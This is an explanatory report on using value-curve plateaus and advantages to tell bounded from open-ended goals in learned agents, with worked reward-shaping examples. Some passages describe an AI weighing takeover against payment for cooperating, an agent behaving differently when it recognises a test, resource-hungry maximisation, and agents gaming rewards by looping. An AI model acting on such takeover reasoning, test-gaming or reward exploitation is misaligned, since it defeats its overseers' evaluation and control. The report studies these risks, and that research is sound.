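# Value estimates that level off or keep rising as evidence of bounded goals in learned agents

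## What is a bounded objective, and why look for one inside an agent?

A bounded objective is a goal of reaching a target amount of some quantity, beyond which having more does not serve the goal. With an open-ended objective, more is always better. It can be hard to tell which kind a trained software agent has, because training produces a network of numerical weights and no written statement of a goal. One possible test uses the agent's value estimate, an internal prediction of how well things will go from the present situation onward. As the agent gets more of the quantity, the estimate should keep rising if the goal is open-ended, but level off at the target if the goal is bounded.

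Two imaginary agents gather fuel cells in simulated warehouses. Both trained where cells were plentiful, but the capped agent's reward stopped growing at ten cells, while the uncapped agent's reward never stopped growing. An observer later watches them in a warehouse that never holds more than six cells. Both agents collect all six, so the observer can't tell which is which. If q is the number of cells held, a natural formula for the capped goal is min(q, 10), the smaller of the two numbers. Up to six cells, this equals q, which is also the uncapped goal. Bets don't distinguish the agents either, because both value a coin flip between two cells and six exactly as much as four cells for certain.

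Stocking the warehouse with fifty cells and watching what the agent does is often the right test, but the result can mislead. The capped agent might carry on past ten to have spares in case it miscounted, while the uncapped agent might stop at ten because the eleventh cell is too far away to be worth the trip. An agent that can recognise a test might stop at ten only because it knows it is being tested. Nobody can run the test for the largest amounts. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for shaping how AI systems value money and computing power, points out that developers cannot safely train on genuine opportunities to take over the world, so they have to rely on behaviour at small stakes carrying over to enormous ones.

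Using a value estimate avoids some of this difficulty. A researcher can feed the network an observation in which the agent already holds fifty cells and read the estimate, without handing over any cells or letting the agent act. But this works only if the networks learned the difference between the two rewards during training. If both agents had trained only in warehouses with six cells or fewer, the two rewards would have been identical throughout training, and any gap between the estimates at fifty cells would reflect only how each network happened to extrapolate.

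A developer who wrote a cap into the reward still has to find out whether the agent learned one, and rereading the reward code won't show this. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that it is unsafe to assume that a model trained to maximise a reward will act to optimise it, a common belief that the paper calls the Objective Satisfaction Assumption.

### Reward, value and where to find them

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* describes a loop in which the agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number for how good or bad the current state of the world is. The return is the cumulative reward. Most systems discount it by multiplying a reward t steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35, and a reward of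 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

The value of a state is the discounted return an agent can expect from there. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview, defines it for a policy π (the agent's rule for choosing actions) as

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

$Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy afterwards. The difference $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$ is the advantage of that action, or how much better it is than following the policy from the start. For an agent that accumulates things, a more informative quantity is Q for picking up one more unit minus Q for holding still in the same state, which we call the advantage of adding. An agent with a target should estimate this advantage as zero or negative once it has enough.

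Many systems have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates value. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the critic's feedback to the actor as a temporal-difference error, $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the estimate for the current state. A positive error means the outcome was better than the critic predicted, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action.

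So the critic is the natural place to look for a plateau. However, *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) notes that the critic typically helps train the actor but does not generally take part in decisions. In such a system, an engineer could delete the critic after training and the agent would act exactly as before. The critic's estimates are therefore good evidence about the reward that shaped the actor, but only indirect evidence about what the actor now pursues.

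Most language models have no critic that outsiders can inspect, but researchers can train a probe, a small and usually linear model that estimates a quantity from the network's activations (the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output). Sometimes the activations for different states line up from bad to good along a single direction, called a value direction. The distance along it can stand in for a value estimate, though its units are arbitrary and it may not track discounted return.

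### Four goals that are easy to confuse

"Enough" can mean several things, and the differences are clear only when the goals are written down. In the table, q is the amount held and $q^{*}$ is the target, here ten units.

| Goal | Formula | 5 units | 10 units | 20 units | 40 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | $-\lvert q - q^{*} \rvert$ | −5 | 0 | −10 | −30 |
| Threshold | $\min(q, q^{*})$ | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
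| Bounded but always rising | $1 - e^{-q}$ | 0.993 | 0.99995 | 0.999999998 | just under 1 |
| Unbounded with shrinking gains | $\log q$ | 1.61 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 3.69 |

A setpoint goal counts overshoot as a failure, just as a room can be too hot for its thermostat setting. Under a threshold goal, any surplus neither raises nor lowers the score. A goal that scores an amount by its natural logarithm is unbounded, because every doubling of the amount adds about 0.69 to the score.

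The formula $1 - e^{-q}$ is bounded in the mathematical sense because it never exceeds 1, but it also never stops rising. An agent with this goal would therefore always take another unit if doing so had no downside. By the definitions at the start, its objective is open-ended, even though its utility (the score the formula gives) has a ceiling. Only the setpoint and the threshold are bounded objectives. In practice, the difference between a ceiling and a target can disappear, because a standard 32-bit floating-point number stores $1 - e^{-q}$ as exactly 1 from 18 units upward.

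A ceiling on utility affects which gambles an agent accepts. Forethought recommends a stretched version of the formula, $u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$, where w is wealth in dollars and α is 0.01 in the running example. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. An agent with this utility function prefers 70 dollars for certain to a coin flip between nothing and any fortune, however large, because 70 dollars gives it slightly more than half the maximum possible utility. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so a large enough prize can still change the agent's choice. Given a choice between 500 dollars for certain and a coin flip between 1 dollar and a prize, the agent takes the flip if the prize exceeds 250,000 dollars.

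Forethought warns that an agent near its utility ceiling may not lose interest in gaining more. Differences in utility describe which gambles an agent prefers, but they don't by themselves determine how hard it will work for the next dollar. People work less hard as they get richer because effort has a downside for them. An agent without that downside could have a utility of 0.99995 and still keep collecting money at full speed.

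This report examines the inference that if an agent's value estimate stops rising once the quantity passes some amount, the agent's objective is bounded at that amount, and if the estimate keeps rising, the objective is open-ended. The formula $1 - e^{-q}$ is a problem for this inference because it shows that an open-ended objective can produce a curve that no instrument could distinguish from a flat one.

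### Why a target might make an agent safer

Much of the interest in bounded objectives comes from worry about maximisation. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to produce catastrophe, and they prove that it does under certain conditions. They reason that human preferences are too complex to write down, so the objective is always somewhat wrong, and a more capable AI does more harm by pursuing it. Under the same conditions, simple or even random behaviour is safe. They propose limiting the AI's capability by the right amount.

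Millidge (2022), in *Preventing Goodheart with homeostatic rewards*, would change the reward instead. (The title misspells Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimises for it.) He draws on hunger, an example of what biologists call homeostasis. A hungry animal seeks food, but each mouthful is worth less than the one before, and past fullness more food becomes unpleasant. If evolution had hard-coded a fixed reward for eating, any animal that found a surplus would eat until it died. Millidge proposes giving an AI's reward a similar negative feedback loop, so that success at a goal lowers the reward for pursuing it further and eventually makes that reward negative. An agent with several goals would then switch to a neglected one well before it drove any single goal to an extreme. One way to formalise this is to penalise the squared distance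 from each target. Missing one target by four units then gives a penalty of 16, while missing two targets by two units each gives a total of only 8, so the agent does better to spread its shortfalls.

Millidge names several weaknesses in the proposal. The thresholds need tuning, and the penalty has to start before behaviour goes badly wrong. He gives human obesity as an example of a loop that evolution calibrated for scarcer and blander food. Preferences that shift with appetite are also inconsistent over time, so a trader can buy goods cheaply from a sated agent and sell them back when it is hungry, although Millidge thinks the delays keep the losses small. He also points out that a homeostatic reward is equivalent to a fixed reward that depends on the agent's internal state as well as the outside world. A researcher who plots value against food therefore has to know how hungry the agent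 was, or the plot will mix several curves together. It's not obvious, either, that a target avoids the argument of Marklund and colleagues, since "hold ten units" is still a fixed objective about outcomes.

Knowing whether an AI's wants are bounded also has a more immediate use, because developers could simply satisfy wants that are. Mallen (2026), in *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, argues that developers could satisfy some unintended motives, such as a drive for high scores from a grader, with very few resources, and that leaving them unmet needlessly turns a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. The plan depends on knowing what the AI wants. If a tenth of its motivation is ambitious and the rest is easily satisfied, the ambitious part can still drive its behavior after the rest has been satisfied. Mallen regards identifying the preferences as probably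 the biggest obstacle at present, and when he tried his procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. Measuring preferences from inside the network would help if the measurements were reliable.

Forethought's proposal requires something weaker than a target. Suppose an AI puts its chance of a successful takeover at 50% and its chance of receiving a promised payment for cooperating at 51%. If its utility is linear in resources, it will cooperate only for a payment worth nearly the whole universe. With the ceiling formula and α = 0.01, about 394 dollars is enough. Forethought concedes that an AI with no interest in acquiring resources would plausibly be better still, but doubts that developers could train one, because resources help with almost any goal and training tasks keep rewarding their acquisition. Researchers have begun trying to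 instill this kind of utility in language models, including in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) and *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026).

### The cost of making sure

The best-known objection to relying on targets comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, describes an agent that wants only ten paperclips. When the tenth seems to be finished, the agent could still have miscounted, so checking again is always worth more to it than stopping. It could therefore use most of the available resources for recounting, leaving little for anyone else. Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion.

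Suppose an agent's goal is a threshold at ten sound paperclips, and each clip has a 1% chance of a hidden defect. Ten clips give an expected score of 9.9. An eleventh raises it by about 0.095, a twelfth by 0.005 and a thirteenth by 0.0002. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so if making clips has no downside, the agent keeps making them. A setpoint removes the reason to make spares, since too many sound clips is also a failure, but it doesn't remove the reason to keep recounting the clips.

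Any real penalty for effort, or any competing goal, eventually stops this. With a penalty of 0.001 per clip, the agent stops at twelve. How reassuring that is depends on the size of the penalty, and a very capable agent may find ways to reduce it, for instance by handing the checking to a second program that has no other goals and no penalty for effort. A deadline is perhaps the cleaner fix, because if the goal is ten clips by noon, nothing the agent does after noon can improve the result.

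The objection also affects what a value curve can reveal. The paperclip agent with defective clips has a bounded objective, but its value estimate still rises very slightly past ten clips. The estimate might keep rising over a much wider range if it were plotted against computing power or spare factories, because the agent would use those to make sure it had met its goal. A plateau in paperclips therefore does not rule out an agent that would use up the planet's resources to check its count.

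## What shape should a value estimate take when the goal is a target?

A value estimate should rise until the target and then level off for only one kind of target and one way of giving reward. If the reward is given differently, the estimate can be completely flat for an agent with an unbounded goal, and for an agent with a target it can be lowest exactly at that target. Both can happen without any change in the agent's preferences.

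Suppose an agent manages a store of identical units. At each step it can add one unit, remove one or hold. The store has no size limit, the environment is deterministic, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the agent has a target, it is ten units. The agent acts optimally for its reward, and its value estimate is exactly right. Real critics are much less accurate, but a test that fails even with perfect estimates will not work on them either.

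The value curve is the value estimate plotted against the number of units, with everything else held fixed. A plateau is a stretch of the curve where adding units does not change the estimate.

### Reward on the level

One option is to reward the agent at every step based on q, the number of units it currently holds. The reward is q for the open-ended goal, min(q, 10) for the threshold, and −|q − 10| for the setpoint.

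With the threshold, an agent at ten units can hold forever and collect 10 at every step, which is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Below ten it should add. The value at each amount is then the current reward plus 0.9 times the value at the next amount up, so we can work backwards from the target:

$$V(9) = 9 + 0.9 \times 100 = 99, \qquad V(8) = 8 + 0.9 \times 99 = 97.1$$

Three more steps give 94.4 at seven units, 91.0 at six and 86.9 at five. At fifteen units the agent already receives the maximum reward, so the value is 100 again, which is the expected plateau.

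The curve flattens gradually as it approaches ten, though, with no sharp corner there. The sixth unit raises the value by 4.1, and the next four raise it by 3.4, 2.7, 1.9 and 1. The gains shrink because an extra unit keeps the agent one step ahead only until it would have reached ten anyway. A researcher might therefore see signs of a target before the agent reaches it, but a gradual bend is weak evidence because discounting can produce one without any target.

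Up to ten units, the setpoint reward is 10 lower per step than the threshold reward, so the value curve is 100 lower, at −13.1 for five units and 0 for ten. Above ten, the threshold curve stays flat, but the setpoint curve falls from its peak. An agent with fifteen units has to shed five to get back to the target, which is as bad as having to add five, so its value is again −13.1.

The open-ended agent adds at every step. Its present stock earns q per step forever, which is worth 10q, and the units it has yet to add are worth another 90. So

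$$V(q) = 10q + 90$$

which gives 140, 190 and 240 at five, ten and fifteen units. If all rewards worked like this, a researcher could tell the three goals apart by looking at the curve above ten units.

### Reward on the change

Many rewards instead depend on how an amount changes. A game might give a point for each coin when the player picks it up, and nothing for keeping it. The equivalent in the store is to reward the agent only when the amount changes. For the open-ended goal, the agent gets +1 for adding a unit, −1 for removing one and 0 for holding the amount steady.

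The agent still adds units at every step, so its value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, whether it has five units, fifteen or a million. The curve is flat throughout, even though the agent never has enough units to stop adding more.

This happens because a value estimate counts the reward still to come, not how satisfied the agent is so far. When reward depends on the level, units collected earlier keep producing reward, so past success raises the estimate. When reward depends on the change, those units have already produced all their reward, so the agent's prospects are the same as those of an agent that has just started. If the store had room for only twenty units, the curve would even slope down, because the agent would still want every unit but fewer would remain to collect. The value would fall from 7.9 at five units to 6.5 at ten, 4.1 at fifteen and 0 at twenty.

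The setpoint curve turns upside down because each step towards ten now earns a reward of 1 and each step away earns −1. Starting from five units, the agent collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656, or about 4.1. Starting from fifteen, it collects the same by shedding five units. At ten, no improvement is possible, so the value is 0, the lowest on the curve. The total reward can never exceed the agent's initial distance from ten. The threshold curve is about 4.1 at five units and 0 at both ten and fifteen, so it still has a plateau, but falls to it.

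Researchers build rewards of this kind. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, set out a theory of how animals learn to keep quantities such as blood glucose and body temperature steady. They define drive as the distance between the body's state and its setpoint, and reward as the amount by which an outcome reduces drive. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the work that followed, uses the same definition. An accurate critic trained on such a reward should give its lowest estimates when the simulated animal is neither hungry nor cold, provided nothing is about to disturb it. A high estimate would therefore suggest unmet need rather than contentment.

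### Why the goal can stay the same while the curve changes

The two setpoint rewards rank the agent's options in the same order, even though one gives a peak and the other a dip. The table below compares the total discounted reward from three ways of behaving, starting at five units.

| Behaviour from five units | Reward on the level | Reward on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Add five units, then hold | −13.1 | 4.1 |
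| Hold at five | −50 | 0 |
| Add forever | −66.3 | −1.8 |

Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that, for paths ending at the setpoint, the discounted sum of rewards equals the starting deviation minus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of later deviations. With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes straight from five units to ten passes through deviations of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, whose discounted sum is 9.05. Its discounted sum of rewards is therefore 5 − 0.1 × 9.05, or about 4.1. Because the starting deviation is the same whatever the agent does, the path that maximizes the discounted sum of rewards also minimizes the discounted sum of later deviations.

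The proof requires γ to be below 1. Without discounting, an agent that starts at five units and ends at ten collects a total reward of 5, whether it goes straight there or goes up to a hundred first. Keramati and Gutkin take this as a reason for animals to discount, since an animal that didn't could delay correcting a dangerous deviation without losing any reward.

A broader theorem explains why the curves can differ so much. Ng, Harada and Russell proved it in 1999 while studying reward shaping, the practice of adding extra reward to help an agent learn faster. Careless shaping can change what the agent should do. Klassen (2016) gives an example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem. Designers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting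 point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The same loophole appears in the store example if an agent earns 1 for each unit it adds while the store holds fewer than ten, and loses nothing for shedding units. The agent fills the store to ten, then sheds a unit and adds it back forever.

Ng, Harada and Russell closed the loophole by charging the agent for moving away as well. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

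$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Over three steps the additions come to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because everything in the middle cancels. As the number of steps grows, discounting shrinks the term with the last state towards zero, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence that number, because it has already started in s₀. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount from a given state, and the best policy stays the best. The value estimate, however, changes from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s), and as Klassen notes, this holds for any policy and not just the optimal one.

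The two kinds of reward in the store differ by exactly this sort of addition, apart from a change of scale. Write f(q) for the reward on the level and set Φ(q) = f(q)/γ. Then the reward on the change is

$$f(q') - f(q) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,f(q) + \gamma\Phi(q') - \Phi(q)$$

With γ = 0.9, the fraction in front is 1/9, so we divide the curve for reward on the level by 9 and subtract f(q)/0.9 to get the curve for reward on the change. For the open-ended goal, this gives (10q + 90)/9 − q/0.9, which is 10 at every q. For the setpoint at fifteen units, it gives −13.1/9 + 5/0.9, which is 4.1.

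The potential can be any function, which makes it hard to infer a goal from a value curve. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, point out that if Φ equals the original value function, the new value is zero in every state. By the same reasoning, some potential will give an open-ended agent any chosen value curve, including the threshold agent's plateau. Suppose that from ten units upward, adding a unit earns 10, holding earns 1 and shedding one earns −8. This reward is simply 9 times the open-ended reward on the change, plus 1 per step. The best policy there is to add forever, and its value is 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 at every amount, which matches the threshold agent's plateau.

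Two such agents might behave identically from the start of training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a 2003 result by Wiewiora about simple learners that keep their estimates in a table. One learner receives the shaping reward and starts with every estimate at zero, while another receives no shaping reward but starts with its estimates equal to the potential, Φ(s). Given the same experience, their tables always differ by Φ(s), so if both usually pick the action with the highest estimate, they make the same choices throughout. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming the result holds for neural networks, where the shape of the target can affect what the network learns.

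One condition of the theorem is that the potential must not grow without limit, because then the last term might not vanish. The open-ended potential in the store does grow, but only by about one unit per step, and multiplying by 0.9 each step outweighs that growth, so the last term still vanishes.

Endings are more of a problem in practice, because they can make the two rewards favour different behaviour. Suppose the store has an exit that ends the episode, after which the agent receives nothing. With reward on the level, a setpoint agent at five units does best to leave at once, because it then collects only the present −5 and avoids the rest of the −13.1. With reward on the change, leaving earns nothing and staying earns 4.1, so the agent stays. Bahrpeyma gives the usual remedy, setting the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode. In the store, this would mean rewarding the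 agent with 5 for leaving, as though leaving had made up its whole shortfall.

### The advantage of adding

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, Φ(s), so it doesn't change how those actions compare. Schulman and colleagues use this to show that shaping leaves the advantage function unchanged for any policy. The advantage of adding, measured above the suspected target, is therefore a more reliable test than the height or slope of the curve.

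At fifteen units, with the open-ended reward on the level, adding is worth 15 + 0.9 × 250 = 240 and holding is worth 15 + 0.9 × 240 = 231, so the advantage of adding is +9. With the reward on the change, adding is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and holding is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the advantage is +1. The value curve is flat in the second case, but the positive advantage still shows that the agent prefers adding.

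The threshold agent gets 0 either way, since another unit makes no difference to it. For the setpoint agent with reward on the level, the values at fifteen and sixteen units are −13.14 and −17.83, so the advantage of adding a unit is 0.9 × (−17.83 + 13.14), or −4.2. With reward on the change, adding is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4.69 = 3.22 and holding is worth 0.9 × 4.10 = 3.69, so the advantage is −0.47.

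In each pair, the number for reward on the level is nine times the other, because changing the scale of a reward changes the scale of every advantage. The size of the advantage therefore means little unless we know the units of the reward, but its sign doesn't depend on them. For an open-ended agent, the advantage of adding is positive at every amount. Once the agent has enough, the advantage is zero for a threshold agent and negative for a setpoint agent.

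There is a mathematical reason to focus on comparisons between actions. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) develops a way to measure how far apart two reward functions are while ignoring differences that leave the ranking of policies unchanged. It uses the result that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by potential shaping, a positive change of scale, and a redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes that keeps the average reward the same. To remove these differences, one of its methods takes the expected reward of an action, subtracts the value of the current state under some fixed policy and adds the discounted value of the next state, which gives the advantage of the action under that policy.

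The numbers depend on the choice of policy. With reward on the level, the advantage at fifteen would be −9 instead of −4.2 if the setpoint agent had to hold forever after adding its sixteenth unit. The penalty is smaller when the agent is assumed to start correcting the mistake immediately.

The test must also use a large enough amount. At five units, with reward on the level, the advantage of adding is positive for all three agents, at +9 for the open-ended agent and +3.7 for the other two. A positive advantage at fifteen units rules out a target of ten, but not a target of a thousand. The goal $1 - e^{-q}$ still looks like a threshold in practice, because its advantage of adding at fifteen units is only about 0.0000003.

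Precision can also be a problem for more ordinary goals. With γ at 0.99, the open-ended agent rewarded for changes in the amount has a value of 100 at every amount, but the advantage of adding is only 1. If the critic's estimates for the two actions are each off by 1%, the errors can hide that difference.

Many critics output V and not Q, so a researcher has to calculate the advantage from the next states' values and the rewards for reaching them. Comparing only V at sixteen units with V at fifteen gives the right sign if reward depends on the level, because adding and holding earn the same reward during the current step. But if reward depends on the change, the comparison gives 10 − 10 = 0 for the open-ended agent. This false plateau appears again because the comparison omits the reward of 1 that gives the agent its incentive to add the unit.

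### Goals that are finished once

Some targets only need to be reached once. Suppose the agent receives 10 the first time its store contains ten units and nothing at any other time. Its value rises as it approaches the target, from 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6, at five units to 10 at nine units, where the prize is one step away. Once the agent has collected the prize, its value drops to zero at every amount, including five.

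The number of units alone no longer predicts the value, because an agent with five units may or may not have already reached ten. A researcher who shows the critic a store with fifteen units must also show whether the agent has collected the prize. If the observation leaves this out, the critic can only output some average of the values for the two cases.

Above ten units, the advantage of adding is zero for this agent, as it is for the threshold agent. The two differ in how they value shedding a unit. At ten units with reward on the level, the threshold agent values shedding at 10 + 0.9 × 99 = 99.1 and holding at 100, so shedding has a disadvantage of 0.9. With reward on the change, the disadvantage is 0.1. For the agent that has collected its one-time prize, shedding and holding have equal value. This might matter a good deal in practice, because an agent that has to keep its ten units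 has a reason to guard them, unlike one that only had to reach ten.

Designers often add one-time bonuses for reaching milestones to some other reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on reward functions generated by language models, notes that making a bonus one-time stops an agent from collecting it repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which course of action the agent prefers. For example, an agent with a setpoint of six and a reward based on the level would normally stay at six. If it is offered a bonus of 15 for first reaching ten, it does slightly better by climbing to ten and coming back, because it gains 10.9 from the bonus after discounting and loses 10.6 from the detour. A bonus paid at every step can do more damage, since it may reward the agent for putting off finishing.

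The next table lists the results. The row for the one-time prize assumes that an agent with ten or more units has already collected the prize.

| Goal | Reward | 5 units | 10 units | 15 units | Shape of the value curve | Advantage of adding at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | On the level | 140 | 190 | 240 | Straight rise | +9 |
| Open-ended | On the change | 10 | 10 | 10 | Flat everywhere | +1 |
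| Threshold | On the level | 86.9 | 100 | 100 | Rise, then plateau | 0 |
| Threshold | On the change | 4.1 | 0 | 0 | Fall, then plateau | 0 |
| Setpoint | On the level | −13.1 | 0 | −13.1 | Peak at the target | −4.2 |
| Setpoint | On the change | 4.1 | 0 | 4.1 | Dip at the target | −0.47 |
| One-time prize | On first reaching 10 | 6.6 | 0 | 0 | Rise to 10 at nine units, then drop to zero | 0 |

### Which rewards can the evidence tell apart?

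A value estimate is one of several kinds of evidence about an agent's reward, and some kinds rule out more rewards than others. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which rewards each kind would leave possible if a researcher had an unlimited amount of it.

The behaviour of a perfectly optimal agent leaves the most open. Any reward that makes the same actions best in every state fits equally well. In the store, an agent that always adds could have a reward of q, log q or $1 - e^{-q}$. It could even have the threshold reward, if it happens to keep adding past ten because nothing counts against it. (Skalse and colleagues avoid this last case by assuming that the agent sometimes takes every action that ties for best.)

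An agent that makes mistakes reveals more, as long as it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. A common model is the Boltzmann-rational policy, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta A}$, where A is the action's advantage and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. Suppose β is 1 and the agent receives reward on the change. At fifteen units, the open-ended agent is 2.7 times as likely to add as to hold, the threshold agent is equally likely to do either, and the setpoint agent is 1.6 times as likely to hold. We can therefore infer the advantage of adding from how often the agent adds, without looking inside it. Skalse and colleagues prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the reward except for potential shaping and redistribution of reward among the outcomes of an action. Real agents' mistakes may not follow this pattern,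 however.

The Q-function leaves the least ambiguity about the reward, because potential shaping changes it and can therefore be detected. A researcher who knows Q exactly and knows where each action leads can recover the reward as $r = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$. For the open-ended agent holding at fifteen units, this gives 231 − 0.9 × 240 = 15 with reward on the level, and 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 with reward on the change. So the full set of action values can show whether the agent was rewarded for the level or the change, as well as whether its goal is bounded. The value curve alone contains much less information, because it has one number for each state and the Q-function has three.

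Even an exact Q-function gives no information about the reward for moves that can't happen. In the store, no action takes the agent from five units to fifty in one step, so any reward for that jump would fit the evidence. Skalse and colleagues show that this can matter when an environment changes. If a reward can depend on where an action leads, what a researcher learns from Q in one environment may put no limit on the reward in another where actions have different effects. A store that starts accepting deliveries of 45 units would be a small example.

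Outside knowledge about the reward can make up for weaker evidence. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, for agents whose choices are noisy in a similar way to the Boltzmann model, even unlimited behaviour determines a reward only up to potential shaping if the reward can depend on both the state and the action. If the reward depends only on the state, behaviour can sometimes determine it up to a constant. This requires that only a constant potential would add the same amount for every action in a state. The store meets this condition because adding, shedding and holding lead to different amounts, and shaping would add the same to all three only if those amounts had the same potential. So a researcher who knows that the reward depends only on the amount held can rule out the shaped alternatives and tell a target from an open-ended goal at any amount the agent's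 behaviour covers.

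## How is a value curve read out of a network?

The value curves for the store assumed that the agent's estimates were exact and that anyone could look them up. With a real network, a researcher has to find the value estimate, check that it isn't really an estimate of something else, and check that the agent acts on it. This takes six steps:

1. Choose a readout: the critic's output, a probe or a value direction.
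2. Vary the amount the agent holds and nothing else.
3. Fit rising, levelling and peaked curves, and estimate where any bend lies.
4. Measure the advantage of adding.
5. Move the target and see whether the bend follows.
6. Edit the readout inside the network and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

### Choosing a readout

The simplest readout is the output of a critic, such as the one in an agent trained to play the survival game Crafter. This output is already in units of discounted reward, and getting it requires no extra training. However, the actor's choices may not match the critic's estimates, especially at amounts that never occurred in training.

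Without a critic, the researcher can train a probe to predict return from the network's activations. She records the activations in many situations, lets the agent play on from each one, and adds up the discounted reward that follows to get the probe's target. The probe may learn a plateau from these totals that the network doesn't represent. If the reward stops growing at ten units, so do the totals, and a probe that can combine thousands of activations may be able to reproduce the plateau even if the network encodes only the number of units the agent has. One precaution is to train the probe where value varies for other reasons, such as the distance to the next unit, and only then vary the number of units. Another is to train a second probe on invented returns that level off at seventeen units. If that probe fits just as well, the plateau at ten is no evidence about the agent.

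A researcher can find a value direction without data on returns by averaging the activations over good outcomes and over bad outcomes, then subtracting one average from the other. But "good" can mean reward, approval or cheerful wording, among other things, and the direction may have little to do with the reward used in training. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, a study that trained language models on mazes, the directions for reward and punishment were nearly opposite, and their effects were already present before the maze training.

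### Plotting the curve and finding the bend

In ordinary play, an agent with fifteen units has usually been playing longer than an agent with five, so it has less time left. Suppose an episode in the store lasts twenty steps. The open-ended agent starts with nothing, adds a unit at each step and receives a reward equal to its current number of units, without discounting. Its value is 190 at the start, 180 at five units, 145 at ten and 85 at fifteen. The value falls because fewer steps remain, not because extra units have stopped helping. With ten steps left, each extra unit would still add 10 to the agent's value. A researcher who plotted these values against the number of units might wrongly conclude that the agent had more than enough.

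The researcher edits the observation so that only the amount changes, while the agent's position, the time left and the units within reach stay the same. For a language model, the researcher can use a set of prompts that differ only in a number. The amounts should run from well below the suspected target to well above it, perhaps from zero to thirty for a target of ten.

Three shapes cover most of the goals in the store: a steady slope, a slope that levels off, and a peak. The last two can also appear upside down when reward depends on the change. A curve that levels off has more adjustable parameters than a straight line, so it nearly always fits a little better. It is fairer to compare how well each curve predicts amounts that the researcher left out of the fit.

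A simple fit can put the bend in the wrong place even when the data are perfect. When reward depends on the level, we can fit a straight rise followed by a flat line to the threshold agent's exact values from 0 to 20 units. The best fit bends at about 7.7 units instead of 10, because discounting rounds off the corner. Fitting the discounted curve with the target as an unknown gives the correct value of 10, but this requires knowing the discount factor or estimating it as well.

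The researcher can estimate a margin of error for the bend by drawing many random samples from the test situations, refitting the curve to each one and measuring how far the bend moves. She should also repeat the test on several agents trained from different random starting weights, since even a thousand readings from one network are evidence about only that network. Testing amounts far above the target also helps, because the value for a logarithmic goal still grows there by a roughly constant increment with each doubling. Readings at 20, 40 and 80 units are therefore more informative than readings at 11, 12 and 13.

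### From the curve to the agent's choices

An agent with a flat curve may still prefer to add, so the researcher also needs to estimate the advantage of adding. Probes can estimate such comparisons in language models. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied three models in two environments. One was a five-by-five grid in which the model had to reach a goal but could see only the neighbouring cells. A linear probe on the model's activations predicted how good each of the four moves was, as measured by the distance to the goal on the part of the map seen so far. The other was a simulated web shop. To estimate the value of clicking on a product, the researchers let the model continue from that click 40 times, then trained a probe to pick the better of two clicks. In the store, a similar probe would compare adding with holding at fifteen units.

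The probes often identified a better action than the one the model chose. In the grid, the probe was right and the model wrong in 34.2% to 58.3% of states, depending on the model, while the reverse happened in at most 1.8%. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent the value of actions without reliably using it. Alternatively, the models may represent only the map, and the probe may rank the actions itself. However, the probes also did well where the best route was a detour around an obstacle, which would be hard for a linear probe to compute from a map alone.

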